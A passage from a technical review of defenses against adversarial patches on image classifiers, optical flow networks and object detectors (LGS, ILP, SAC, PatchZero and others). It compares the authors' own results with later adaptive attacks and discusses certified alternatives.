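$$\lVert\nabla x\rVert=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}$$

They rescale this so that the smallest value in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and call the result $g(x)$. Next they divide the map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. If the average of $g$ in a block is 0.1 or less, they set the whole block to zero, which spares most of the picture. The defended image is

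$$D(x)=x\odot(1-\lambda\,g(x))$$

with $\lambda g(x)$ clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Despite the name, the formula doesn't blend neighboring pixels together. It darkens pixels that differ sharply from their neighbors. With $\lambda=2.3$, a pixel of brightness 0.8 and $g=0.3$ comes out at 0.8 × 0.31, or about 0.25, and any pixel with $g$ above 0.43 in a selected block turns black.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS with Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They optimized the patches against the undefended classifier and placed them at random along the image border. This is a static attack, although they describe it as white-box. The table shows the accuracies they reported.

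| Defense | No patch | 42×42 | 52×52 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 69.4% |
| Digital Watermarking | 52.8% | 67.7% | 66.2% | 64.6% |

LGS lowers clean accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points, but the patches then barely reduce it further. With a gentler setting of $\lambda=1.5$, clean accuracy is higher (72.7%), but accuracy falls to 55.7% with the largest patch. LGS restored 90.5% of 1,000 images carrying the larger "toaster" patch of Brown and colleagues, and Digital Watermarking restored 80%.

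In the last row, Digital Watermarking does better with a patch than without one. Chiang and colleagues saw the same thing in their own experiments and attribute it to the defense always removing part of the image. It usually removes the patch if there is one, but on a clean image it removes part of the object that the classifier needs.

### The BPDA test of LGS

Naseer and colleagues knew that defenses of this kind had fallen to BPDA, and they ran a BPDA attack of their own. They picked 1,000 images and one patch size, 42 by 42, and gave the attack the same target label, location and number of iterations against every defense. The attack reached its target on 88% of images with no defense, 73.3% with JPEG compression, 75% with a median filter and only 18% with LGS. They concluded that LGS is "by far the most resistant to BPDA". (Digital Watermarking came second at 25.6%, but the paper is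 inconsistent about whether the defense already knew the patch's location in that test, so the figure is hard to interpret.)

The attack ignored the defense in the backward pass, which amounts to treating LGS as the identity function. This is a problem because LGS, unlike JPEG compression, is meant to change the patch a great deal, and how much it changes each pixel depends on the attacker's choices.

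In a simplified case, a pixel of brightness $x$ sits next to one that stays black, so the difference between them, $g$, is $x$. Without the blocks and the rescaling, the defense outputs $x(1-2.3x)$, or 0 once $x$ exceeds 0.43. An attacker who wants to maximize this output, starts at $x=0.1$ and follows the true slope, $1-4.6x$, will stop near $x=0.22$, where the output is 0.11. An attacker who uses the identity's slope instead, which is always 1, will raise $x$ all the way to 1, and the defense will turn the pixel black.

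In a real patch, the attacker can do better than 0.11 by also brightening the neighbor, which removes the contrast and lets both pixels pass at full strength. The identity gradient does not reflect this benefit. Naseer and colleagues attribute their result to LGS suppressing the patch's high-frequency noise, which they say limits what BPDA can achieve, but this assumes that the attacker keeps making noisy patches.

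The test was also narrow in other ways. The 18% success rate leaves out images that got a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose. The 42 by 42 patch was the smallest of the three in the main experiment, so the attacker had the fewest pixels to change.

### What Chiang and colleagues did

Chiang and colleagues kept the original classifiers, VGG19 for Digital Watermarking and Inception v3 for LGS. They allowed patches only in the corners of the image, where a patch rarely covers the main object, and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. They first ran IFGSM against the undefended classifiers to check that the defenses worked as claimed, then ran it again with the defense included in the optimization.

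| Accuracy under attack | 42×42 | 52×52 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS, static attack | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS, adaptive attack | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking, static attack | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking, adaptive attack | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The static rows are close to the published results. Digital Watermarking's 56% is somewhat below the 63% that Hayes reported. The 78% for LGS is higher than Naseer and colleagues' figure, and even higher than the accuracy they measured for Inception v3 on clean images, so the two groups probably used different images or counted them differently. That doesn't matter much for the comparison between the static and adaptive rows. The static rows also rule out the objection that Chiang and colleagues set the defenses up badly in order to break them, which matters because the same paper proposes a rival defense.

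Under adaptive attack, accuracy with LGS was 14%, 5% and 3%, only slightly above the 11.0%, 2.8% and 0.8% that Naseer and colleagues measured with no defense. The attacks differ, so the gap isn't a precise measure of what LGS adds, but the results show little sign that it still protects the classifier.

### Why the two attacks differ

Digital Watermarking's mask leaves no gradient at the pixels it blanks, which is the loss of information that Hayes described. Chiang and colleagues got around this with BPDA, replacing the mask with the identity function in the backward pass.

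That stand-in can fail completely against a mask, but it worked here, and Chiang and colleagues don't analyze why. One likely reason is that the mask was already unreliable. In Hayes's own test, it failed to restore 37% of the images with small untargeted patches, and an attacker who can keep adjusting the patch after seeing the masked result has many more chances to find one that works. The saliency map also changes whenever the patch does, so the mask may not cover the same pixels from one step to the next.

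For LGS, Chiang and colleagues backpropagated through the smoothing step itself, without a stand-in, because $g$ and the multiplication by $1-\lambda g(x)$ both have ordinary derivatives. The choice of blocks is still a hard threshold with no useful derivative, but they found that the gradient from the smoothing step alone was enough for the attack to work. This corresponds to the attacker in the example above who uses the derivative $1-4.6x$ instead of 1.

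LGS resisted one adaptive attack and collapsed under another. The gradient was not the only difference between the two attacks. Naseer and colleagues' attack had to produce a particular label, whereas Chiang and colleagues' attack could produce any wrong one, which is easier. Naseer and colleagues did not run identity BPDA against LGS under their own rules, so the two effects can't be separated exactly. But an untargeted static attack left 78% accuracy on the same classifier, so dropping the target label was not enough to break LGS.

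### The same defenses on smaller images

Chiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes), this time with patches anywhere in the image. They used 400 images from each set and averaged the results over three networks.

On CIFAR-10 with a 5 by 5 patch, accuracy with LGS fell from 22.1% under the static attack to 0.5% under the adaptive one, about the same as the undefended networks' 0.4%. Accuracy with Digital Watermarking fell from 59.3% to 15.6%, still above the undefended networks, but the defense also lowered clean accuracy from 66.5% to 45.3%. On MNIST with a 2 by 2 patch, LGS raised accuracy under the static attack from 80.1% to 90.0%, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 60.7%, lower than with no defense.

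Neither defense paper gives a method for choosing the thresholds and smoothing factor on new data, so Chiang and colleagues searched by trial and error. Their results exclude cases where no values they tried worked even against the static attack, which ignores the defense. If anything, this exclusion favors the defenses.

### How far the result reaches

The re-test shows that these two defenses do not protect a classifier from an attacker who knows how they work. The restriction to corners makes this more convincing, because an attacker with more locations to choose from could do at least as well. A stronger attack might also reduce the remaining accuracy of 14% or 13% to zero.

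But Chiang and colleagues tested only digital patches, each made for a single image. A printed or universal patch could be harder to get past LGS. An attacker who doesn't know which defense is running might also do no better than the attacks in the static rows. Breaking two defenses doesn't show that every empirical defense will break.

### The first certified patch defense

Chiang and colleagues concluded that a defender needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, and the same paper proposes the first certified defense against patches, which uses interval bound propagation. For one patch location, the method replaces every pixel in the patch with the whole range from 0 to 1 and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer, which gives a lowest and highest possible score for each label. If the right label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score,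 no patch at that location can change the answer. The verifier repeats this for every location, and the defender trains the network to pass the check as often as possible. On MNIST with 2 by 2 patches, the best network was provably safe on 91.6% of images. On CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches, it was provably safe on 24.9%, and accuracy under an actual attack was 29.1%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. The training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 33.9%, although a larger network later reached 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy. Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

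*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) cites the re-test as evidence that both older defenses fail against a strong adaptive attacker. Its own certified defense works on ImageNet. It uses networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. Research on certified defenses continues, and *MRCert* (2026) evaluates its certification on the full ImageNet validation set.

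### LGS since 2020

The re-test results are now six years old, and researchers rarely propose LGS as a serious defense against an informed attacker. They still use it as a baseline, probably because it is simple and needs no training. Scheurer and colleagues applied it to estimating motion between video frames. Zheng and colleagues included it in their object detector benchmark, where it did well against static patches but was easier to bypass once the attacker rewarded smoothness. In simulated driving, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes LGS's smoothing as too weak to remove all the adversarial noise, and *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that LGS did not prevent a patch attack on a driving model.

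Recent papers still repeat the original claims about LGS. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) says that LGS resists BPDA best among defenses against localized attacks, and *IPG* (2025) says that it achieves robustness with minimal damage to clean accuracy. Both statements match what Naseer and colleagues reported, but someone who read only these descriptions would badly overestimate the defense.

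In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) list LGS at 53.86% "robust accuracy" with a ResNet-50 classifier against Brown and colleagues' patch attack, which takes no account of LGS. They don't mention the 2020 re-test. Their table makes LGS look safer than *PatchGuard*, at 30.96%, and another certified defense, at 35.02%, even though those two come with proofs and the LGS figure only describes performance against a single attack.

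## Independent re-tests on optical flow

An optical flow network takes two consecutive video frames and estimates how far and in which direction each pixel moved between them. Self-driving cars and programs that recognize human actions in video use these estimates. An image classifier gives only one label per picture, so a defense can black out part of the picture and still leave enough to get the label right, whereas an optical flow network has to give an estimate for every pixel.

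Scheurer and colleagues tested two defenses, neither of which they had designed, on seven flow networks. One was LGS, which Chiang and colleagues had already broken on classifiers, and the other was Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP), a newer defense of the same type. The white-box attacker in these tests knows the network and every step of the defense.

### Patches on video

Researchers measure flow with the endpoint error (EPE), the average distance in pixels between two sets of motion vectors $u$ and $v$:

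$$\mathrm{EPE}(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert u_i-v_i\rVert_2$$

If a point moved 10 pixels to the right and the network estimates 7 to the right and 4 down, the error at that point is 5 pixels. The formula usually compares a prediction with the true motion, but it can also compare two predictions.

In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) made the first adversarial patches for optical flow networks. They pasted the same patch at the same place in both frames and optimized it to reverse the direction of the predicted vectors. A patch covering less than 1% of the image could severely degrade the predictions. FlowNetC's predictions were wrong even far from the patch, while SpyNet's barely changed.

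In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) explained why FlowNetC is so vulnerable to adversarial patches. Its correlation layer matches small pieces of the first frame to pieces of the second, and each piece covers only 31 by 31 pixels. A repetitive pattern inside the patch matches itself in many positions, and later layers spread the resulting errors outward. RAFT and PWC-Net match much larger pieces, which usually include some of the real scene. Schrodi and colleagues enlarged FlowNetC's pieces to 103 pixels, improved its training and called the result Robust FlowNetC.

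### Inpainting with Laplacian Prior

ILP marks suspicious blocks much as LGS does, but it uses the second derivative of the image, which is large where brightness changes abruptly and zero where it changes at a constant rate. It then unmarks pixels whose own second derivative is small. ILP fills the remaining marked pixels by extending the surrounding colors inward, whereas LGS darkens them.

ILP was proposed in 2020 for action recognition. According to Scheurer and colleagues, the original tests used only static patches and didn't measure how ILP affected the flow itself. The improvement in those tests was also on FlowNetC, the network with the most room for improvement.

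Scheurer and colleagues chose settings for both defenses to best protect FlowNetC against the static patch while changing its clean output as little as possible. For LGS, they chose a smoothing factor of 15, where Naseer and colleagues had used 2.3. With the higher factor, LGS turns a pixel in a marked block black if its rescaled gradient is above 0.067, rather than 0.43. They used the same settings for all seven networks.

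### Getting a gradient through both defenses

Several steps in LGS and ILP have no useful derivative, so the attack uses BPDA with the stand-ins below.

| Step | Defense | Stand-in for the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting blocks | both | identity |
| Re-checking single pixels | ILP | identity |
| Clipping the amount of darkening | LGS | identity inside the valid range, zero outside |
| Inpainting | ILP | identity at untouched pixels, zero at filled ones |

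Clipping caused most of the lost gradients in LGS. Inpainting is so slow that Scheurer and colleagues didn't try to differentiate it.

Because the last two rows leave removed pixels with no gradient, the attack adds a penalty on the patch $P$ itself:

$$L_{\text{LGS}}=L_{\text{flow}}+\alpha\lVert\nabla P\rVert,\qquad L_{\text{ILP}}=L_{\text{flow}}+\alpha\lVert\Delta P\rVert$$

$L_{\text{flow}}$ is the average cosine similarity between the original and attacked flow vectors outside the patch, so minimizing it pushes the attacked vectors to point the opposite way. The penalty uses first derivatives against LGS and second derivatives against ILP, to match what each defense measures. The penalty doesn't pass through the defense, so it has a gradient even at pixels the defense has removed. Lowering the penalty smooths the patch, and once the patch is smooth enough to stay below the threshold,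 the flow loss has a gradient again. The weight $\alpha$ was $10^{-8}$ throughout.

All the patches were universal and 100 pixels across. Scheurer and colleagues optimized them on KITTI driving footage, usually for 2,500 steps, with random positions, slight rotations and slight changes of scale. They tried up to ten combinations of optimizer, step size and method of keeping pixel values valid, made four patches with each, and reported the most damaging combination.

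In the tuning runs, the strongest attack on undefended FlowNetC used gradient descent with a step size of 100 and changed the output by 76.28 pixels on average. Adaptive attacks with the same settings changed it by only 3.44 pixels against LGS and 3.17 against ILP, while adaptive attacks with small IFGSM steps changed it by 22.64 and 57.46 pixels, respectively. An evaluator who used only the settings that worked best on the undefended network would have wrongly concluded that both defenses withstood an adaptive attack.

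### Results on seven networks

The robustness score is the endpoint error between the system's output on a clean frame and its output on the same frame with a patch, excluding the patch area. Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores on 200 pairs of KITTI frames. "Adaptive" means a patch optimized against the defense in that column.

| Network | No defense, static | LGS, static | LGS, adaptive | ILP, static | ILP, adaptive |
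|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 1.78 | 2.97 | 3.27 | 3.11 | 3.25 |
| SpyNet | 1.48 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 3.34 | 4.13 | 3.29 | 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

The FlowNetC row shows the same pattern as the classifier results. Both defenses look excellent against the static patch, but adaptive patches undo much of LGS's protection and most of ILP's. The attacker doesn't need to know which defense is running. A patch made against LGS scores 23.04 on the network with ILP, and one made against ILP scores 10.99 on the network with LGS.

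Fixing the network helped far more than filtering its input. LGS still lowers FlowNetC's score from 73.74 to 23.36 (lower is better), but Robust FlowNetC scores 1.78 with no filter, under a patch optimized directly against it.

In the other six rows, both defenses make the score worse, and most of the increase already appears with the static patch. With that patch, LGS raises RAFT's score from 0.33 to 1.45, and the adaptive patch adds only 0.01. The defenses also reduce accuracy on clean frames, where LGS raises RAFT's error against the true motion from 0.63 to 1.42 and ILP raises it to 1.36. The error increases proportionally less for less accurate networks such as SpyNet, which goes from 24.03 to 25.15 with LGS.

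### The checkerboard patch

The adaptive patches for RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer were full of fine noise, which both defenses are built to detect, even though the penalty should have made them smooth. Scheurer and colleagues suspected that these patches changed what the defense did to the rest of the frame and had little effect on the network itself.

To check this, they made a black-and-white checkerboard without any optimization. Its sharp edges give it very large first and second derivatives, so the defenses are almost certain to find it. The checkerboard hardly affected RAFT without a defense, which scored 0.19. RAFT scored 1.45 with LGS and 1.53 with ILP, about the same as under the optimized patches. Of the seven networks, all but FlowNetC did roughly as badly under the checkerboard as under the adaptive attack.

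The defenses damage clean frames because ordinary street scenes contain many sharp edges, which are what the defenses are most likely to flag when no patch is present. The rescaling step makes this worse. If the sharpest edge in a clean frame has a gradient of 0.4 and some useful texture has a gradient of 0.04, LGS rescales the texture to 0.1, multiplies by 15 and, if the block is marked, turns the texture black. With a checkerboard of gradient 1 in the frame, the texture rescales to 0.04, which gives 0.6 after multiplication, so it keeps 40% of its brightness even if its block is still marked. If the block drops below the threshold, LGS does not change it.

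With the checkerboard in place, the defense mostly damages the patch and leaves much of the scene intact. The flow estimate changes a great deal because the scene is visible to the network again.

### What the robustness score leaves out

This matters for how to read the table, because the score compares two outputs of the defended system and doesn't involve the true motion. If a patch somehow made RAFT with ILP perfectly accurate, the score would still be about 1.36, the size of the error on clean frames. A supplementary table from Scheurer and colleagues gives RAFT's error against the true motion instead:

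| RAFT with | No patch | Optimized patch | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| LGS | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| ILP | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

(The optimized patch is the static one in the first row and the matching adaptive one in the others.)

Attacking the defended network makes it more accurate. RAFT with ILP under adaptive attack is even slightly more accurate than undefended RAFT under the static patch. So the claim that the defense lowers robustness is true of RAFT only in the sense that RAFT's output becomes less stable. The doubled error on ordinary frames, shown in the first column, would matter more to someone deciding whether to install ILP.

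The 0.68 also isn't evidence that ILP protects RAFT, because the attacker's loss rewards any departure from the network's original prediction. When the defense has already degraded that prediction, the easiest way to change it is to improve it. A patch optimized to increase the error against the true motion might do much more harm, but Scheurer and colleagues don't report one.

The defenses still fail on FlowNetC. Under the adaptive attacks, the error against the true motion rises from 16.70 on clean frames to 34.41 with LGS, and from 16.46 to 65.02 with ILP.

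### Other footage

Scheurer and colleagues repeated the tests on four more datasets. Results on two of them, HD1K (real road scenes) and Spring (a recent, very detailed animation), were broadly similar to those on KITTI. On HD1K, ILP cut FlowNetC's score from 67.24 to 0.60 under the static patch, and the adaptive patch raised it back to 53.63.

The defenses did better on the older computer-generated datasets, Sintel and Driving. In one version of Driving, RAFT scored 4.74 without a defense and no worse than 3.98 with ILP under any of the three kinds of optimized patch. In another version of the same scenes, ILP made RAFT's score worse. Images in Sintel and Driving have fewer of the abrupt edges that trigger the filters, and on Sintel the defenses barely changed accuracy on clean frames. That fits the checkerboard explanation, since a defense that does little damage to clean frames leaves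 little damage for a patch to remove. The side effects were worst on real street footage, the kind of input these defenses would have to handle in a car.

### Other defenses for flow networks

Scheurer and colleagues limit their conclusion to detect-and-remove defenses for optical flow. They tested two, both based on image gradients, and think that more specialized methods might still work. Another limitation is that the defense settings came from a search on FlowNetC alone. Gentler settings might have avoided harming RAFT's results on clean frames, but they would probably have let more patches through.

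A different kind of defense had appeared shortly before their paper. *Spatially Constrained Adversarial Attack Detection and Localization in the Representation Space* (Kim, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) introduced SADL, which detects patches by comparing the network's internal activations with those on clean frames and searching for a compact region where they are unusually high. On KITTI, SADL perfectly separated clean frames from frames with a 153-pixel patch when the network was RAFT (an AUC of 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing), but its AUC for PWC-Net was only 0.58.

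With a 51-pixel patch, the figures fell to 0.61 and 0.52. Kim and colleagues play this down, arguing that small patches have little effect. But in their own tests, the small patch raised PWC-Net's error from 12.55 to 16.27, almost as much as the large one, which raised it to 17.01.

SADL only detects and locates the patch. Kim and colleagues leave repairing the frame to future work, so SADL avoids the damage that LGS and ILP do to clean inputs but doesn't restore the flow. They optimized their patches against the flow networks alone, so these are static results. They didn't try an adaptive attack, which would add SADL's anomaly score to the loss, probably with a stand-in for the step that counts unusual activations.

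More recent work has not settled the question. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) includes optical flow among its tests, but the attack is a faint perturbation spread over the whole first frame and optimized for 10 steps. The results therefore provide little evidence about patches, whose pixels can take any value.

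## Defenses that detect and mask the patch: the authors' own tests and later attacks

LGS, ILP and Hayes's saliency masking find patches with fixed rules about sharp edges or influential pixels. Later detect-and-mask defenses use richer signals, often learned by a network from examples of patches. Several designers of these later defenses attacked their own systems before publishing. Unless otherwise noted, a white-box attacker in this section knows both the defense and the protected model.

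### Signals that give a patch away

SentiNet, which Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino designed for image classifiers, relies on the fact that a universal patch works on almost any scene. It finds the region that most influenced the predicted label, cuts it out and pastes it onto other, clean images. If most of those images then get the same label, the region is probably a patch. But an ordinary object can have the same effect. For example, a street scene with a large dog pasted over the middle may well be labeled "dog". SentiNet therefore also pastes a meaningless pattern of the same shape onto the clean images to measure how much of the effect comes from covering part of the image.

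Its designers reported that it withstood attackers who targeted its individual parts. But the pasting test works only if the patch carries its label from one image to the next. A patch made for a single image doesn't have to do that. Karmon and colleagues' single-image patches failed when moved by one pixel, and such a patch would probably pass SentiNet's check. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, list SentiNet among the defenses that depend on strong assumptions, though they didn't test it. (This is a different Chiang from the one whose team re-tested LGS on classifiers.)

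Saliency is also hard to use with object detectors. A hiding attack lowers the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, which leaves no prediction for the defense to trace back to the patch. According to *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), which introduced the NutNet defense, saliency maps for object detectors show hiding patches and ordinary background as having similar effects.

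Jedi uses entropy instead, a measure of how varied the pixel values are within a small window:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels in the window with brightness level $i$. An 8 by 8 window in which all 64 pixels differ in brightness has an entropy of 6 bits. If half the pixels are black and half are white, the entropy is 1 bit, however they are arranged. Jedi flags windows with high entropy, uses a neural network to extend them to the full shape of a patch, and paints over that area.

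An image can have strong edges but low entropy. The black-and-white checkerboard that Scheurer and colleagues used to trigger LGS has an entropy of only 1 bit. To keep entropy low against Jedi, an attacker could restrict the patch to a few brightness levels or add a penalty based on a smoothed version of $H$. Jedi's protection then depends on whether such low-entropy patches can still fool the model.

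PAD locates patches by combining two cues. A patch's content usually has little to do with its surroundings, and its image quality often differs from theirs because it was made separately. A general-purpose segmentation model turns the suspicious areas into clean outlines, so PAD needs no training on patches. To evade PAD, an attacker would have to make the patch resemble its surroundings while still fooling the defended model, and would probably need a stand-in for the gradient of the segmentation step.

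NutNet looks for patches by reconstructing the input with a network trained on ordinary images. Parts that it reconstructs badly are probably not ordinary. The reconstruction error has a useful gradient, so an attacker can add it directly to the loss, as Carlini and Wagner did with their penalty for untypical images. Only the cutoff for masking needs a differentiable approximation.

None of these signals is a necessary property of a patch. Zheng and colleagues compare many such defenses under the same conditions and conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass them.

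### Patches that violate a detector's assumptions

Chiang, Chan and Wu measured how well defenses work when an attacker makes a patch without a property that the defense looks for. They attacked two earlier defenses on YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, with one patch on each person in the INRIA collection of photographs. The score is mean average precision (mAP), the AP averaged over object classes. INRIA labels only people, so its mAP is the AP for people.

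One defense, called ROC, trains the detector to recognize an object only from what lies inside its box, which should help if the patch is elsewhere in the picture. With the patch on the person, ROC scored 2.6 after a 10-step attack, compared with 6.0 for the undefended detector, and both fell to zero by 100 steps. On COCO, a larger collection with many kinds of object, ROC also scored lower than the undefended detector, 15.7 against 26.1 after 30 steps. Much of that gap existed before the attack, because ROC had lowered the score on clean images from 52.3 to 34.9.

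The other defense was LGS. To get around it, they made the patch smooth with a penalty much like the one Scheurer and colleagues later used. The table gives the mAP on INRIA.

| Attack steps | No defense, ordinary patch | No defense, smooth patch | LGS, ordinary patch | LGS, smooth patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 52.4 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 75.4 | 69.4 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 75.0 | 63.1 |
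| 100 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 73.3 | 58.5 |

Requiring the patch to be smooth slows the attack but barely weakens the final patch. After 10 steps, the smooth patch does far less damage to the undefended detector than the ordinary one, but after 100 steps the two are nearly equal. An evaluation that stopped at 10 steps would have found no advantage to smooth patches against LGS.

The score of 58.5 still overstates what LGS can withstand. It was falling when the test ended, and Chiang, Chan and Wu note that they computed the patches for LGS on clean images, without the defense. Their attacker knew what LGS detects but had no gradient through it. An attack that used this gradient had already broken LGS on classifiers.

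### Segment and Complete

*Segment and Complete* (2022) describes SAC, a defense for object detectors. It uses a segmentation network trained to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. A second step, called shape completion, then repairs the mask, because an attacker may be able to hide part of a patch from the network, and the pixels left unmasked can still disrupt the detector.

Shape completion assumes that the patch has one of a known set of shapes, such as squares of certain sizes. Let $\hat M$ be the network's mask and $S$ the set of all permitted shapes in all positions. The Hamming distance $d_H$ counts the pixels on which two masks disagree. The completed mask is

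$$\bigcup\,\{M'\in S:\ d_H(\hat M,M')\le\gamma\}$$

SAC masks every permitted shape within distance $\gamma$ of what the network found. If the true patch is one of those shapes, the completed mask covers it entirely.

Suppose the only permitted shape is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and the network finds all but the top two rows of a patch. The true square differs from the network's mask at 20 pixels, as do the squares one and two rows lower. A square shifted one column to the side differs at 36 or more. With $\gamma=20$, SAC masks the first three squares, which together span 12 rows, so it covers the whole patch and 20 pixels of background.

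If the network finds nothing, every permitted square differs from its empty mask by 100 pixels, which is more than the 20 allowed, so SAC masks nothing. The guarantee therefore holds only if the network segments the patch roughly correctly. Nothing guarantees that it will, so SAC is an empirical defense, even though its second step, shape completion, is proven. An attacker has to fool the network over a larger part of the patch than without shape completion, or use a shape outside the permitted set.

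To make the network harder to fool, SAC's designers used what they call self adversarial training, in which the network also learns from patches optimized against itself. They report that SAC is robust under adaptive attacks. *PatchZero*, in which Xu, Xiao and colleagues present a similar defense built at about the same time, says these attacks pass the gradient through the on-off decision for each pixel as if that step were the identity function.

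SAC's physical test provides less evidence about how it would perform against an informed attacker. The test used APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs with 60 types of printed patch, according to Zheng and colleagues. After its network was trained on outlines of patches from the same collection, SAC reduced the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%. The patches were made without knowledge of SAC, and about 92% of the attacks failed even with no defense.

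### PatchZero

Xu and colleagues designed PatchZero for image classifiers, object detectors and video classifiers. A neural network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch. PatchZero marks the pixels above 0.5, widens the marked area slightly and fills it with the average color of the dataset. If $M$ is 1 at marked pixels and $\bar x$ is the average color, the protected model receives

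$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot\bar x$$

It needs no list of permitted shapes. In one test, a version trained only on square patches also removed diamonds and octagons.

The jump at 0.5 blocks the gradient. For their adaptive attack, Xu and colleagues used BPDA with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, as the stand-in for the threshold. For a single patch pixel, leaving aside its effect on the mask elsewhere, this gives

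$$\frac{\partial x'}{\partial x}\approx(1-M)-(x-\bar x)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial x}$$

When PatchZero has marked the pixel, the first term is zero. The second term remains, so the attacker can still learn how to change the patch, which would be impossible if the mask were treated as fixed.

Xu and colleagues believe their sigmoid gives a stronger attack than SAC's identity function, but they had no SAC code to test this on, and the formula gives little reason to expect it. The slope of an ordinary sigmoid centered on the threshold stays between 0.235 and 0.25 for all probabilities, so its gradient is almost the identity's divided by four. When the mask covers the whole patch, an attack that uses only the gradient's sign takes the same step with either function. A much steeper sigmoid would behave differently, but its slope would be almost zero at pixels the detector is sure about, where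 the attacker most needs a gradient. They don't report the steepness they used.

Their attack also maximizes only the protected model's error, with no loss term for the detector, so the detector affects the attack only through the gradient above. When the mask hides the whole patch, this gradient shows whether revealing a small part of the current patch would raise the error. If revealing it would lower the error, the gradient does not steer the patch toward evading the detector, even though the fully visible patch might fool the model.

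#### What their attacks found

Xu and colleagues used three attacks, each confined to a patch. Masked PGD works much like IFGSM from a random starting point, Masked AutoPGD also adjusts its step size, and Masked CW uses a loss from Carlini and Wagner. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and on RESISC-45, a set of aerial and satellite images, and AP on the object detection set PASCAL VOC. "Perfect mask" means the defense was given the patch's location.

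| Data and attack | No defense | Perfect mask | PatchZero, static | PatchZero, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Masked PGD | 14.35% | 81.42% | 75.60% | 55.46% |
| ImageNet, Masked AutoPGD | 9.40% | 81.34% | 76.80% | 70.02% |
| ImageNet, Masked CW | 49.57% | 81.37% | 74.24% | not reported |
| RESISC-45, Masked PGD | 3.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| RESISC-45, Masked AutoPGD | 1.7% | 87.2% | 85.0% | 76.4% |
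| PASCAL VOC, Masked PGD | 6.5% | 43.0% | 41.5% | 35.1% |

PatchZero does much better under adaptive attack than LGS did. On ImageNet, the best adaptive attack still lowers its accuracy by 26 percentage points from a clean 81.48%, while the static attack lowers it by only about 6. Xu and colleagues' ImageNet results under Masked PGD don't support their claim that PatchZero's advantage over earlier defenses grows under adaptive attacks. PatchCleanser, a certified defense that covers different parts of the image in turn, scored 64.30% there, which is below PatchZero's static figure but above its adaptive one. PatchCleanser faced only a static attack in that test, so its score isn't directly comparable with PatchZero's adaptive figure.

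Some of the attacks were more restricted than a real patch attacker would be. The classifier tests with Masked AutoPGD and the PASCAL VOC test allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ImageNet test with Masked PGD allowed any value. That may explain why PatchZero kept 70.02% accuracy against AutoPGD, normally the stronger method, but only 55.46% against plain PGD. Xu and colleagues also placed the patches at random, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst location for each image.

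Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend checking that a larger budget helps the attacker, and the video results fail this check. When the patch grew from 5% to 10% of the frame, PatchZero's accuracy rose from 81.68% to 82.67% under adaptive Masked PGD and from 73.27% to 76.24% under AutoPGD. The test had only 202 videos, so these gains amount to two and six videos and could be chance. A larger patch may also be easier to detect. But an attacker with a larger area can leave part of it unchanged, so a thorough attack should do at least about as well as with a smaller one, and this attack ran for only 20 steps.

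Even small gaps in the mask can substantially reduce accuracy. On RESISC-45, the detector found 99.8% of patch pixels under the static AutoPGD attack and 98.8% under the adaptive one. Since a patch has about 5,900 pixels, the average number missed rose from about 12 to about 71. Accuracy under the adaptive attack was 10.8 points below what a perfect mask achieves. If the detector missed 1.2% of all patch pixels and this caused at least 10.8% of images to fail, the mask must have covered, on average, nearly nine-tenths of the patch in those images. Xu and colleagues also blame uncovered pixels, especially at the border. SAC's shape completion addresses this problem but has to assume a shape for the patch.

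They also show a patch that the detector missed entirely because its texture resembled the background. Their adaptive attack does not reward this resemblance, so an attacker who knows about the detector might find many more such patches.

### Why training on adaptive patches helps

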